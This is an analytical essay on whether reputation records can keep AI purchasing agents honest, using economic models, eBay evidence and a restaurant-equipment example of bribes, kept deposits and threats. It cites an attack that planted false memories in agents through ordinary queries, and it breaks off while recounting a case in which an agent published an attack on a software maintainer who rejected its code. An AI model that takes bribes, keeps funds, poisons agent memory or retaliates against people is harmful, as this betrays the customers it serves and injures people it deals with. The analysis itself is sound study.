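# Reputation as an incentive for AI agents to keep to norms in repeated dealings

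## How a record of past conduct can act as an incentive

Reputation is what others believe about someone based on that person's past behaviour. It works as an incentive when those beliefs affect later dealings. For example, a trader known for cheating loses customers, and the prospect of losing them is a reason not to cheat. Economists have long studied this mechanism in human markets. It may also work on AI agents, which are AI systems that act on their own in dealings with others, usually on someone's behalf. A typical agent is built around a language model and has tools that let it read web pages, send messages and make payments. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and can change or replace it.

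Suppose an agent buys kitchen equipment for small restaurants. It holds each restaurant's deposit while it compares suppliers, places an order and checks the delivery. One month, a court orders the refund of a $2,000 deposit to a restaurant whose oven never came. That same month, a supplier offers the agent $300, left off the invoice, for every order the agent sends its way. Another supplier, whose fridges failed inspection, threatens to post dozens of bad reviews unless the agent waives the inspection and pays.

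Each case sets a norm (a rule that others expect the agent to keep, whether it comes from law, contract or custom) against an immediate gain. The agent would breach the norm if it held on to the $2,000, collected the $300, or ended the threat by accepting some bad fridges. Payments between agents can be legitimate. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes two personal assistants that want the same holiday accommodation, where one gives way in return for money it can spend on its own user's other requests. The $300, by contrast, is a bribe because the restaurants bear the cost and are never told about it.

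### How much agents already buy

Agents already spend real money, mostly on shopping for consumers. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse on September 8, 2026. Osmonbekov reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (2026) that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up by the company's earnings call six weeks later. Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200.

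A second figure comes from Forter, a company that screens online orders for fraud. Its *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that orders placed by agents on its network from November 26 to 30 were 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. The average agent order was $218, against $98 for direct purchases. The multiple is so large partly because the 2025 base was so small, and it doesn't show how much of all commerce agents now handle. As a check on that figure, PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026) reports that, in the week of Muse's launch, Visa's chief executive saw people taking up AI to shop, but payment by agents lagging behind.

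Agents are also likely to do more purchasing for businesses, as in the restaurant example. Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, expects companies to use procurement agents that reorder stock and finance agents that pay invoices. The other party to the transaction may then be an agent too. Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard for dealings between consumers' agents and businesses' agents.

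### From conduct to record and back

The incentive depends on a loop. The agent acts, someone observes the action, the observation enters a record, people form a view of the agent from the record, they treat the agent differently as a result, and that treatment affects what the agent does next. The loop can break at any of these steps.

The first requirement is that others can observe the agent's conduct. If the $2,000 refund doesn't arrive, the restaurant knows, and the court can find out. The $300 is much harder to detect, because the restaurant gets a working oven at a slightly higher price than it might have paid. If the agent gives in to the threat, the supplier who made it has good reason to keep quiet. Observers can also mistake an accident for misconduct. *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (Jurca and Faltings, 2007) gives the example of a delivery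 company that accidentally loses a parcel, which looks to the customer just like carelessness.

Then someone has to report what happened. Early research on eBay, cited by Jurca and Faltings, found that users left feedback on more than half of transactions. That is a high rate for unpaid work, but it leaves many dealings with no entry. People may withhold what they know because it is valuable, or put up with bad service because they have no better option. Others lie, as the supplier with the fridges is threatening to do.

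The report also has to reach the right agent's record. Forter found that 80% of agent orders in the week of November 23 went through stores' ordinary web pages, where the agent fills in the forms as a shopper would. A store without special tools may not realise that an agent placed the order, let alone which one. Andrew Shikiar, who heads a login-standards body called the FIDO Alliance, argues in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that businesses hesitate whenever the stakes are high because they are unsure who is on the other end. One attempt to fix this is ERC-8004, a standard for keeping agents' identities and feedback on a blockchain. But a stable name is of limited use if the operator can replace what runs under it or drop the name.

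Even if the record is accurate, counterparties still have to learn the right thing from it, and most will look only at a numerical score that summarises it. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes one existing marketplace, Agentverse, where a search returns each agent's number of interactions and a star rating, and nothing more detailed about trust. An average of 4.8 stars could belong to an agent that sometimes delivers a little late, or to one that delivers on time but ignores court orders.

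People can then respond to an agent's bad reputation by paying it less, sending it fewer orders, keeping it away from valuable work or refusing to deal with it at all. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies made up of agents, uses a multiplier to raise the pay of agents with a good reputation and sets a minimum reputation for access to work.

Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2025), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, built a full loop of this kind in a simulated job market. Agents bid for jobs, the quality of their work updates a public reputation between 0 and 1, and reputation feeds into who gets the next job. In the standard version the platform ranks bids by

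reputation^0.6 ÷ (price ÷ budget)^0.4

and then adds some random noise. The formula puts a price on a bad record. An agent whose reputation falls from 0.9 to 0.6 has to cut its price by about 46% to keep the same rank, because (0.6 ÷ 0.9)^1.5 is roughly 0.54. That is a heavy penalty, but an agent with low costs can pay it and carry on.

Reputation was also far from the only thing that decided who won. The language model GPT-OSS-120B took 15.0% of the market with an average reputation of 3.34 on a five-star scale, while a simple scripted bidder with almost the same reputation, 3.33, took 5.2%. The model's winning bids averaged 55% of the posted budget, and the script bid 80%. This suggests that bidding low can win a larger share of the market without a better reputation, but the script also went only for the highest-budget jobs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of price.

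Unlike a human worker, one AI agent can do many jobs at once. When Chiu and colleagues let agents take on more jobs per round, those with the best reputations captured a disproportionate share. That concentration makes a good reputation worth more, but it may also leave customers with fewer alternatives, and a customer with no other agent to turn to can't punish the one it has. Jurca and Faltings prove a version of this in their model, where a provider can get away with less cheating when clients have better outside options.

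Finally, the treatment has to affect whatever determines the agent's conduct. According to Birch, agents have no money, rights or liabilities of their own, so lost orders hurt the operator. The operator may respond by changing the agent's configuration, meaning the model, instructions, tools and memory that together determine how it behaves. The agent may also respond without any change to its configuration, if it can see its own record and that record influences its model's output. If neither happens, restaurants gradually leave and the agent keeps taking the $300.

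### Informing and disciplining

The record was still useful in that last case, since the restaurants that left did so because of what they learned from it. A record can help people choose between agents without making any agent behave better, and it's easy to mistake evidence of the first effect for evidence of the second.

Jurca and Faltings distinguish between the signalling and sanctioning roles of reputation. Their example of signalling is a web service, which runs the same program for every client. Some services have better hardware or algorithms, and past feedback helps new clients find them. Their example of sanctioning is a barber, who decides afresh for each customer how much care to take. A rushed shave earns the same money today, so the barber takes care to avoid losing future business through bad feedback. The economics literature has a similar division. In *Seller Reputation*,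 Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008) treat hidden information, where buyers learn what a seller is like, separately from hidden action, where the seller's conduct depends on the prospect of future trade.

In 2007 it was natural to group software with web services. An agent built on a language model fits less neatly there because, although it is a program, it reads each situation and can treat a court order differently from a bribe, or a large customer differently from a small one. Some of its conduct will be a fixed trait that a record can reveal, and some may depend on what consequences it or its operator expects.

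In the restaurant example, suppose the record covers prices and delivery times and correctly shows that the agent is cheaper and faster than its rivals, even after the cost of the bribes. Restaurants that choose the agent on this evidence choose well. But the record gives the agent no reason to refuse the $300, because taking the money doesn't change anything in the record.

A record of past conduct can also discipline providers when it reveals very little about their abilities. Jurca and Faltings discuss earlier work by Chrysanthos Dellarocas in which every provider is equally capable, so feedback has no hidden differences in quality to reveal. Negative feedback still lowers a provider's price or shuts it out of the market, and that threat can be enough to make providers exert effort.

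The simulated job market gives some indication of how strongly reputation disciplines language-model agents. Under the standard contract, a job paid a flat fee, so poor work could hurt an agent only through its reputation. When Chiu and colleagues tied pay to quality instead, the agents spent more of their time on training, so reputation alone had not motivated all the training that was worthwhile. This result concerns skill, though, and provides little direct evidence about whether an agent would turn down a bribe.

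A better reputation doesn't always mean more discipline either. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) points out that a good name attracts business, which becomes something to steal if the operator can abandon the name afterwards with little loss. When an agent holds deposits, the amount its operator could steal grows as more restaurants trust the agent.

### One dealing or many

Reputation gives an agent no incentive in a single dealing with a stranger that nobody else will hear about. In that case, a purely self-interested agent would keep $2,000 it owed unless a court could force it to pay. Repeated dealings create an incentive because the other side remembers what happened and can adjust its terms next time.

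How much future payoffs matter to a decision-maker depends on the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 given to the next period's payoff relative to this one's. If a good record brings the operator an extra $100 a week and the weekly discount factor is 0.9, next week's $100 is worth $90 today and the following week's is worth $81. If the extra $100 continues every week forever, the total is worth $900 today (100 × 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9)). With a discount factor of 0.5, it is worth only $100. Whether either sum is enough to deter a breach depends on how much the breach would earn and how likely it is to be discovered.

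Impatience lowers the discount factor, and so does any chance that the dealings will end. An operator who estimates a one-in-five chance of closing down each week shouldn't give next week's payoffs a weight above 0.8. If both sides know which dealing will be the last, the agent has no future business to protect in it, and this can remove the incentive in earlier dealings too.

A restaurant may fit out its kitchen only once in ten years, so the threat of taking its own orders elsewhere gives it almost no power to punish the agent. Third-party punishment, where people who were not harmed also change how they deal with the agent, is much more powerful. If each restaurant is worth $100 a year to the operator, 400 of them read the complaint about the missing oven, and a tenth of those leave, the operator loses $4,000 a year, compared with $100 if only the harmed restaurant leaves.

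Game theory supports the idea that a record of past conduct can act as an incentive, under certain conditions. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine studied a long-lived player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once but can see every earlier game. According to Jurca and Faltings's account of the 1989 result, a patient enough player is guaranteed a minimum payoff in any equilibrium if the opponents think it possible that the player is committed to a fixed way of acting, such as always dealing honestly. The agent therefore needs customers who can see what it did before, even if none of them return, and a secret payment prevents them from seeing it.

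Speed can both strengthen and weaken the incentive. Agents can deal far more often than people, so the next dealing may be minutes away and the discount factor per dealing very close to 1. But Tomašev and colleagues note that such systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, often too fast for human oversight. An agent could take the $300 on many orders before the first complaint appeared.

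### What a clean record can mean

An agent's record may show no breaches because the agent kept the norm when tempted, because it broke the norm without being seen, or because it was never tempted.

Suppose a restaurant owner thinks it equally likely that an agent always refuses bribes or always takes them. The agent's record covers 500 orders, with no report of bribery. Suppliers offer a bribe on one order in a hundred, and one bribe in ten is discovered. An agent that takes every bribe has a 0.1% chance per order of getting a bad entry, and about a 61% chance of a spotless record after 500 orders (0.999^500). By Bayes' rule, the owner's confidence that the agent is honest should rise from 50% to about 62%. If no supplier ever offered a bribe, it should stay at 50%.

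Suppose the agent has faced two court orders, and nine in ten refusals to comply would reach the record. An agent that always ignored court orders would have only a 1% chance of looking clean, so a clean record should raise the owner's confidence from 50% to about 99%. The owner learns far more from these two visible tests than from 500 orders in which bribery was rare and well hidden.

Records would be more useful if they counted the tests an agent had faced as well as the complaints against it, so that people could tell tested agents from untested ones. Telling an honest agent from one that hides its bribes well would still require better detection.

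## When keeping a good record pays more than one breach

Even a fully revealing record deters a breach only if the operator loses more from the bad entry than it gains from the breach. Suppose restaurants hand the kitchen-equipment agent $10,000 in deposits each month and pay a 2% fee, which earns the operator $200 a month for honest work. Suppose also that every theft is discovered immediately and that there are no running costs. With a monthly discount factor of 0.98, earning $200 a month forever, starting this month, is worth $10,000 today (200 ÷ 0.02).

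Alternatively, the operator could take $10,000 now by keeping one month's deposits. If no restaurant ever dealt with it again, stealing and staying honest would be worth exactly the same. But an operator that can reopen under a new name and regain half its trade at once will also earn $100 a month from next month on, which is worth $4,900 today (0.98 × 100 ÷ 0.02). The theft is then worth $14,900, more than staying honest.

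More generally, call the honest profit per period π, the discount factor δ, the gain from the breach g, and the value of starting again W. Honesty pays when

π ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ g + δW

If V stands for the left side, which is the value of carrying on honestly, the condition becomes

g − π ≤ δ(V − W)

In words, the extra money from cheating now must not exceed the discounted value of the future business that cheating destroys. In the example, the theft brings in $9,800 more than this month's fee but destroys future business worth only $4,900.

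g depends partly on how the agent handles money. If it settled its orders weekly and never held more than $2,500, a theft would be worth about $7,400 in all, and the agent would make more by staying honest, with the same fee and the same customers.

### Why honest trade has to earn a margin

An operator that makes no profit from honest trade loses nothing when its customers leave. This weakens reputation as an incentive in competitive markets, where prices tend to fall towards cost. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, analysed this problem for firms whose customers can't check quality before they buy.

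Their assumptions strongly favour reputation. Every customer hears about a cheat by the next period and never forgets, and the cheat can't reopen in the same industry under another name. There are no courts to enforce promises, and managers care only about money. Even so, if the price of a good product just covers its cost, every firm cheats. Customers foresee this and offer only the price of the poorest product, so nobody makes the better one.

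A higher price solves the problem. Klein and Leffler show that a firm will be honest if cheating for one period earns less than (1 + r) ÷ r times the profit from one period of honest trade, where r is the interest rate per period. At 5% interest, the multiple is 21. This is the earlier condition with W set to zero, because a discount factor δ of 1 ÷ (1 + r) makes 1 ÷ (1 − δ) equal to (1 + r) ÷ r.

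The idea that keeping a good record can pay more than one breach has been traced to Adam Smith, who observed in 1776 that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than other workers of equal or greater skill because customers trusted them with precious metals. An AI agent that holds deposits is in much the same position.

One might expect a price above cost to attract new firms until the margin disappears. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, explains why it can last: the margin also repays what a firm spent on building its reputation. The 1980 working paper behind Shapiro's article gives a simple formula for the price of a product of quality q:

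price = c(q) + r × (c(q) − c(q₀))

Here c(q) is the cost of making the product at quality q, and c(q₀) is the cost at the lowest quality that anyone can sell. A newcomer has no reputation, so it must sell a good product at the price of a lowest-quality one, and it loses c(q) − c(q₀) in its first period. Its profit margin in each later period equals the interest on that loss. This margin is just large enough to stop an established firm from cutting quality, taking the profit and leaving, which Shapiro calls a "fly-by-night" strategy.

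Suppose a thorough equipment check costs an operator $100, a careless one costs $60, and the interest rate is 5% per period. The thorough check has to sell for $102 to keep the operator from cheating. If customers take ten periods to discover careless work, the price has to rise to about $125, because a cheat can collect the higher price for longer. Shapiro shows that poor detection also raises the price. A minimum standard lowers it. If nobody could sell a check that cost less than $80 to do, the original price would fall from $102 to $101, because a cheat would save less.

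Klein and Leffler give another reason why competition needn't destroy the incentive. Firms can compete for customers by spending on things that have no value outside the firm, such as advertising their brands. This spending can use up the extra profit in advance, but a firm that cheats still loses the future income it was counting on to recover what it spent.

Competition among agents may drive fees too low to keep their operators honest. In Chiu and colleagues' simulated job market, one language model won a large share of the work by bidding far below the posted budgets. If rivals pushed the kitchen agent's fee down from 2% to 1%, honesty would be worth $5,000 instead of $10,000, but the deposits the agent could take would stay the same. Restaurants that always choose the lowest fee may therefore weaken the operator's reason to be honest with them.

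### What a good record earned on eBay

The online auction site eBay offers some of the best evidence on whether customers pay this margin. In *The value of reputation on eBay* (2006), Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues ran an experiment with John Swanson, a postcard dealer with a feedback score above 2,000 and a single negative comment. Swanson prepared matched pairs of vintage postcard lots. He sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his usual name and the other under one of seven new names he had created for the study.

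Across 198 pairs, buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more when the seller used the established name. Swanson sold 63% of the lots he listed under that name and 56% of those he listed under the new ones. The same person described, packed and posted all the cards, so the comparison removes most of the differences in skill and quality that complicate other studies. But past customers who had left feedback for Swanson accounted for 24% of the bidding on his usual account and 11% on the new ones, so personal experience may explain part of the 8.1%.

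Resnick and colleagues say they can't tell whether the 8.1% premium is enough to keep a seller honest, because they don't know how much a seller could make by cheating or how many times it could cheat before losing its reputation. A rough calculation gives some idea. The premium on a typical $15 lot was about $1.23, so a seller that took a week's payments and sent nothing would gain about as much as twelve weeks of premiums at the same volume. If that one week ruined the seller's reputation and sent it back to newcomers' prices, the premium would deter the theft at any weekly discount factor above about 0.92. Most businesses are more patient than that, but a seller that could cheat for a few weeks before buyers noticed would have to be much more patient for the premium to deter it.

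The experiment also tested the effect of bad feedback, with a less encouraging result. The researchers gave three of the new sellers one or two negative comments. These sellers sold 14 of 35 lots, while new sellers without negative comments sold 16 of 35, and the researchers found no measurable difference in what buyers would pay. With so few lots, a small effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

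Buyers had reason to care about a seller's earlier neutral or negative ratings. In eBay data from 1999, among sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, 0.71% of sales led to a neutral or negative rating if the seller had never had one before, compared with 2.5% if the seller had already had one. Resnick and colleagues think that most buyers saw only the overall score on the auction page and never clicked through to the comments. A negative comment takes only one point off a small score, so buyers could easily miss it.

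Bad feedback seems to hurt sellers much more when buyers notice it. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed eBay sellers and found that a seller's first negative rating turned weekly sales growth of 5% into a weekly fall of 8%. If those rates lasted four weeks, a seller who started with 100 sales a week would end with about 72 instead of 122.

Later negative ratings hurt sellers far less than the first, and they arrived 25% faster. Sellers may take less care once they no longer have a spotless record to protect, though buyers may also be quicker to complain about a seller others have already criticised. If sellers do take less care, a record protects customers best before its first bad entry.

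### How a better reputation adds to the temptation

So far, the agent's trade has stayed at $10,000 a month. *Tempting the Agent* models what happens when a better reputation brings in more trade, so that the operator has more to lose but can also steal more. The paper treats the agent and its operator as a single decision-maker.

Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe the agent's standing. The reputation level, F, measures how good its ratings are, and the maturity, M, measures how much evidence F is based on. An agent with three perfect ratings has a high F and a low M. F and M together determine v(F,M), the volume of trade customers give the agent. The paper's simulations use √(F × M), so an agent with F at 0.9 attracts a volume of 0.9 if M is also 0.9, but only 0.3 if M is 0.1.

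In each period, an honest agent earns a fee f on every dollar of volume and chooses how much effort to put into the work. More effort costs money now but improves its later ratings. A dishonest agent takes a share θ of the volume, pays a fixed reset cost, and starts again with a low F and M.

When reputation changes slowly, the comparison becomes simple. An extra dollar of volume per period adds f ÷ (1 − δ) to the value of honesty and θ to the value of theft. A better reputation therefore increases the temptation to steal when

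θ(1 − δ) > f

The kitchen agent is exactly on the dividing line, because it can take everything, which makes θ equal to 1 and both sides equal to 0.02. Each extra dollar of monthly trade adds one dollar to the value of honesty and one dollar to the value of theft. If its operator were slightly less patient, with a discount factor of 0.97, an extra $1,000 a month would add $667 to the value of honesty and $1,000 to the value of theft. If the fee were 3% and the discount factor stayed at 0.98, the same growth would add $1,500 to the value of honesty, so a better reputation would make the agent safer.

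In the paper's parameters, a thief takes 70% of the volume, the fee is 6%, and a reset costs 0.05 on a scale where the largest possible volume is 1. A fresh identity starts with F and M both at 0.01. With these numbers and no stake, the formula for slow-moving reputation implies that an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 never gains by stealing, while an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 gains once its volume passes about 0.45. An agent with the lower discount factor could therefore behave perfectly while it is small, grow because of its good record, and then start stealing without any change in its character or patience.

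The researchers also solved the full model by computer for a grid of F and M values, and measured the share of the grid on which theft was the better choice. That share generally shrank as the discount factor rose, and was generally smaller when a thief had to start again from nothing than when it kept its name and took a lower rating. A thief that keeps its name also keeps most of its maturity and much of its trade, so one bad rating may be too light a punishment. This difference depends on how little business newcomers get in the model. In a market where strangers win trade easily, starting again is a much milder penalty.

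These calculations are for an agent that maximises profit, and the researchers leave testing them against data from real agent markets to future work.

### What a stake adds, and what it costs

A stake is money that the operator deposits in advance and forfeits after a proven breach. If the kitchen agent's operator has to deposit half of its monthly volume, stealing $10,000 leaves it with only $5,000 after it loses the stake. Adding the $4,900 from a new identity brings the total to $9,900, just below the $10,000 from honesty.

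That $9,900 assumes that the operator steals once and then runs the new business honestly. But if a new name regains half the trade at once, the operator could keep stealing under new names. Each month it could steal $5,000, forfeit half, and keep $2,500, where honest work would earn $100. These thefts would be worth $127,500 today. The stake would have to be about 96% of volume to make honesty the better choice.

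*Tempting the Agent* allows for repeated theft, but under its standard numbers a thief would lose money by repeating the theft. A new identity attracts only 1% of the largest possible volume, so the thief could take 0.007 from it, far less than the 0.05 it would cost to start again. Moderate stakes therefore depend on new identities being slow to win trade.

The paper also calculates a stake large enough to work whatever the operator thinks about the future:

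threshold = (θ − f − reset cost ÷ largest volume) ÷ (1 − a)

Here, a is the cost per period of locking up a dollar as a stake. If the stake is above this threshold, theft earns less than honest trade even in the current period, leaving aside the cost of effort. With the paper's parameters, the threshold is 59% of volume if locking up money costs nothing and about 62% if it costs 5% per period. For the kitchen agent, which can take everything and pays nothing to reset, the threshold is 98%. A smaller stake can be enough for an operator that values its future trade, but the market then relies again on the operator's patience.

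Honest operators also pay for these stakes. If the $5,000 could have earned 0.1% a month elsewhere, the operator gives up $5 every month, and honesty is now worth $9,750. The single theft is worth about $9,778, because the operator locks up only half as much money after it restarts. In this example, a cost of roughly 1% a year is enough to cancel the benefit of a 50% stake.

When a is greater than 1 − δ, a larger stake can even make theft more tempting for an agent with a lot of trade. In the slow-moving version of the model, this never makes theft the better choice where honesty was better before, as long as the fee exceeds the cost of the stake. The researchers leave open what happens with larger stakes, where honest work could lose money.

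Requiring a higher stake can also lower quality. The paper finds that an honest agent never puts in more effort when the required stake rises, and may put in less. Good ratings bring future trade, but the cost of the stake makes that trade less profitable. A market could reduce the problem by paying interest on stakes or accepting assets that have few other uses.

### Building a record on small trades

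Stealing can pay more than honesty when one order is much larger than the rest. Suppose a hotel group sees the agent's excellent record and gives it an order of $50,000, on top of the usual $10,000 for the month. If the agent is honest, the operator earns an extra $1,000 fee, which brings the total value of honesty to $11,000. If the agent steals everything, the operator has $60,000. Even after forfeiting a 50% stake on the full amount, the operator keeps $30,000, and a new identity brings the total to $34,900.

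The operator would need to stake $53,900, about 90% of the money it holds, to make even a single theft unprofitable. If the platform had based the stake on the agent's normal trade and never raised it, the operator would forfeit only $5,000 for a theft worth $59,900.

Each restaurant in the agent's record trusted it with only a small deposit. An operator that planned to steal $50,000 would have treated those restaurants well too, so even hundreds of satisfied restaurants give the hotel group much less reason to trust the agent with a large sum than with a small one.

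A scoring system can make such a record easy to build. In the eBay system that Resnick and colleagues describe, each satisfied trading partner added one point, whatever the price of the item. Points earned from buying and selling counted toward the same total, although a buyer who pays first has little opportunity to cheat. In an earlier version of their paper, Cabral and Hortacsu (2004) suggest that some sellers build a favourable record by buying before they sell. A hotel group would learn more from a record that listed each transaction's value and the agent's role in it.

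Another approach is to limit how much customers entrust to the agent. Jurca and Faltings describe work by Braynov and Sandholm, who showed that a market can be as efficient as one in which everyone is fully trustworthy if people trust each trader only as far as it deserves. Adjusting the quantity traded can also give sellers a reason to be truthful about how trustworthy they are. Jurca and Faltings object that the proof needs assumptions about costs and prices that most online markets don't meet.

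The hotel group could also keep the $50,000 out of the agent's hands. *Tempting the Agent* describes ERC-8183, a draft standard from February 2026 for holding payments in escrow. The client funds a task in advance, and an evaluator decides whether the provider gets the money or the client gets a refund, so the hotel group would have to trust the evaluator instead. If the whole $50,000 stayed in escrow, a single theft would again be worth $9,900, less than the $11,000 from honesty.

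### When the last transaction is known

Suppose everyone knows that the agent will shut down at the end of December and that its operator cares only about money. In December there is no future trade to protect, so the operator will keep any deposits it receives. Restaurants foresee this and leave no deposits that month. November then becomes the last month with any trade, so the operator gains nothing from a good record and will keep November's deposits too. Restaurants foresee this as well and stay away in November. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, so no restaurant is ever willing to deal with the agent.

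Real markets with known end dates don't always collapse like this, because the argument requires everyone to be certain that the operator is purely self-interested. According to Jurca and Faltings, Fudenberg and Levine's result also holds for a finite series of dealings, so a self-interested operator can still profit for a time by passing as one that is honest on principle.

An uncertain end date prevents the unravelling more simply, because there is no known last month to reason backwards from. The operator applies the ordinary payoff condition with a lower discount factor. If the kitchen agent's business has a 1% chance of closing each month, its monthly discount factor falls from 0.98 to about 0.97, and honesty is worth about $6,700 instead of $10,000. With a 5% chance, honesty is worth about $2,900.

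Customers are in most danger when the operator knows the end date and they don't. Suppose the agent can reach only half of its deposits, so that a theft brings in $5,000, and that its operator could never return to the market afterward. If the operator plans to stay in business indefinitely, honesty is worth twice as much as theft. But if it secretly plans to close, honesty earns only the fees left until then, and theft pays more once 34 or fewer months remain. Restaurants would still see the same good record and the same fee.

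The eBay evidence fits this pattern, though it has other explanations. Cabral and Hortacsu found that sellers received more negative feedback just before they left the site than their lifetime average. Some may have stopped taking care because they planned to leave. Others may have left because their ratings had fallen, as sellers with lower reputations were more likely to leave.

A stake can still deter theft in the last month, when reputation no longer does, if the platform holds it until customers have had time to complain. In the example where the agent can reach half of its deposits, theft in the final month brings in $5,000 and honest work $200, so a stake of more than $4,800 would make the operator better off finishing its orders and closing honestly.

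## Who or what the record belongs to when agents can be copied, altered and replaced

The longer restaurants take to trust a new name, the less the kitchen agent's operator gains by stealing and starting again under a new one. But honest newcomers have to wait just as long.

Suppose the agent settles its orders weekly, so that it can steal at most $2,500 at a time, while honest work is still worth $10,000. If it could take a new name and win back all its old trade the next month, stealing once would be worth $12,300. To make honesty pay better, restaurants would have to make every new agent wait 14 months for its first order. An honest newcomer would lose about $2,460 during that wait, nearly as much as a thief could steal.

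### What free names cost honest newcomers

Friedman and Resnick (2001) proved in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that a community can't avoid some loss of this kind when new names are free. In their model, players in a large population pair off at random each period, and each either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two defectors get nothing. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 2 points, and the cooperator gets −1. After each period a fixed share of players, α, leaves for good and newcomers take their places. Everyone can look up what each name has done, but nobody can tell a real newcomer from a past defector with a new name.

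If names were permanent, players could cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rules in the previous period, which would keep nearly everyone honest. When players can change names freely, a cheat can escape punishment by returning as a newcomer. In theory, the players could deter cheats by agreeing to stop cooperating forever after a single defection by anyone, but in practice one malicious player, or one person who hit the wrong key, would end all cooperation.

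A more robust convention is for newcomers to "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players who sometimes defect against them. If a tenth of the players leave each period, established players need to defect against newcomers about 58% of the time to make the expected loss from starting again equal to the 1 point that a player gains by cheating.

Each of these defections takes 2 points from a newcomer and gives 1 to an established player, so the community loses 1. The average payoff per period falls from 1 to

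1 − α ÷ (2 − α)

which is about 0.95 when α is 0.1. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does noticeably better in a large population whose members make occasional mistakes. Newcomers have to do worse than established players, or cheats would keep starting again, and the least wasteful way to create the gap is to let established players gain what newcomers lose. Higher turnover makes the convention more expensive. With α close to 0.3, the upper limit for the proof, the loss is about 18%. A market where operators create and discard agents quickly would be nearer to that end.

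People without a reputation already trade at a disadvantage. John Swanson's postcards sold for less under his new eBay names, and Friedman and Resnick cite a study of people trading Magic cards, in which the trader without a reputation had to send a card first and hope the other would send one back.

An entry fee would let the community trust newcomers at once, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may shut out poor honest players. In one of the paper's examples, rich players mind losing money only a hundredth as much as poor players. A fee that deters the rich would cost a poor player the equivalent of about 111 points, when a lifetime of play earns at most 10.

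Friedman and Resnick prefer to let people commit to a single name. An intermediary checks a person's identity and certifies one pseudonym for them in each marketplace or forum, using a cryptographic method that prevents it from learning which pseudonym it certified. Players distrust anyone without a certificate, so honest people have a reason to get one. The scheme depends on the intermediary being able to tell one person from another. It could certify one pseudonym for each operator, but it would struggle to do so for each agent, because it isn't clear what counts as one agent.

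### What a name leaves out

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that agents lack most of what reputation needs, and that making names expensive would fix only part of the problem. They set out eight preconditions for a working reputation loop:

- The rated party keeps the same identity over time.
- Its past behaviour predicts its future behaviour.
- It deals with others repeatedly.
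- Both it and the community remember what happened.
- Others can observe its conduct or get reliable reports of it.
- It suffers from a bad reputation.
- A new identity is expensive.
- Onlookers learn from what happens to those who misbehave.

Hu and colleagues trace all eight in humans to having a body, which persists, feels pain and can't be copied. Their title refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has two or more distinct personality states with gaps in memory between them. Courts have long disagreed about how to hold such a person responsible, and Hu and colleagues think agents are a harder case because agents don't have even one body.

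An operator can replace any part of an agent's configuration without changing its name, so a persistent name doesn't guarantee consistent behaviour. Agents with different names may also have a lot in common. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 index in which most of the agents relied on three families of models and differed in how their makers had configured them.

The character a model presents is also easy to change. In one experiment, giving a model a different persona made its output up to six times as toxic. Personas can drift during ordinary conversations too, without anyone changing the instructions. A record of polite, careful service may therefore be weak evidence of how the agent will behave after its persona changes.

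Reputation depends on new identities being hard to obtain, but an operator can copy an agent in seconds. A restaurant that deals with an agent of the same name twice may also be dealing with two different copies. Memory gives little continuity, because an operator can wipe or edit it and outsiders can tamper with it. Hu and colleagues describe an attack that used only ordinary queries to plant false memories in agents, with a success rate of 98.2%.

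They also doubt that a language model can suffer from a bad reputation in a way that changes its later conduct. Experiments on models can partly test this. But some of the eight conditions can hold without the agent's help. A public register still shows the missing oven after the agent's memory is gone, and lost orders hurt the operator whether or not they affect the model.

### How an operator can shed a record

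Hu and colleagues describe three ways to separate an agent from its past, which they call forms of laundering.

An operator can change an agent's model and instructions while keeping its name. Suppose the kitchen agent earns 4.8 stars over 500 orders with an expensive model and instructions to put restaurants first. The operator then switches to a cheap model and tells it to favour suppliers who pay commission. New customers see the same name and rating. The model can also change without the operator's involvement, when the company that hosts it updates it without notice.

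Swapping reduces the record's value as information more than its value as a deterrent. Restaurants can no longer learn much about the agent from the 500 old orders, but the operator still has a reputation to protect, and complaints about the new configuration will reduce its trade. Human firms replace their staff and keep their reputations in much the same way. The deterrent fails only if the operator plans to exploit its reputation and then leave the market.

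By contrast, if the operator keeps the $2,000 refund, closes the name and starts again under a new one, the old record remains accurate but no longer hurts the operator. The operator still bears the cost of rebuilding its trade, which *Tempting the Agent* models, and newcomers' dues add to that cost.

The last method is to clone an agent that people already trust. Someone could question the kitchen agent thousands of times, train a copy to imitate its answers, and offer the copy under another name. Restaurants that tried the copy would recognise the same careful advice and might trust it with deposits. The original always handled deposits honestly, but the copy's owner intends to keep them. Hu and colleagues cite a 2016 demonstration that outsiders can replicate a machine-learning model using only its public interface.

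Cloning seems the weakest of these threats to reputation, because the ratings stay with the original. The copy benefits only if customers treat its resemblance to the original as evidence of honesty. A restaurant that checks names and doesn't pay deposits to new ones would be no worse off with a copy than with any other newcomer.

### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

A record can do little when nobody is accountable for the name it is attached to, as a case from early 2026 shows. An agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to the code of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, and one of the library's maintainers rejected it. The agent then published a 1,100-word attack on the maintainer, who described the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on The Shamblog. The agent's activity log shows that it posted the attack 8 hours into a 59-hour stretch of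 work.

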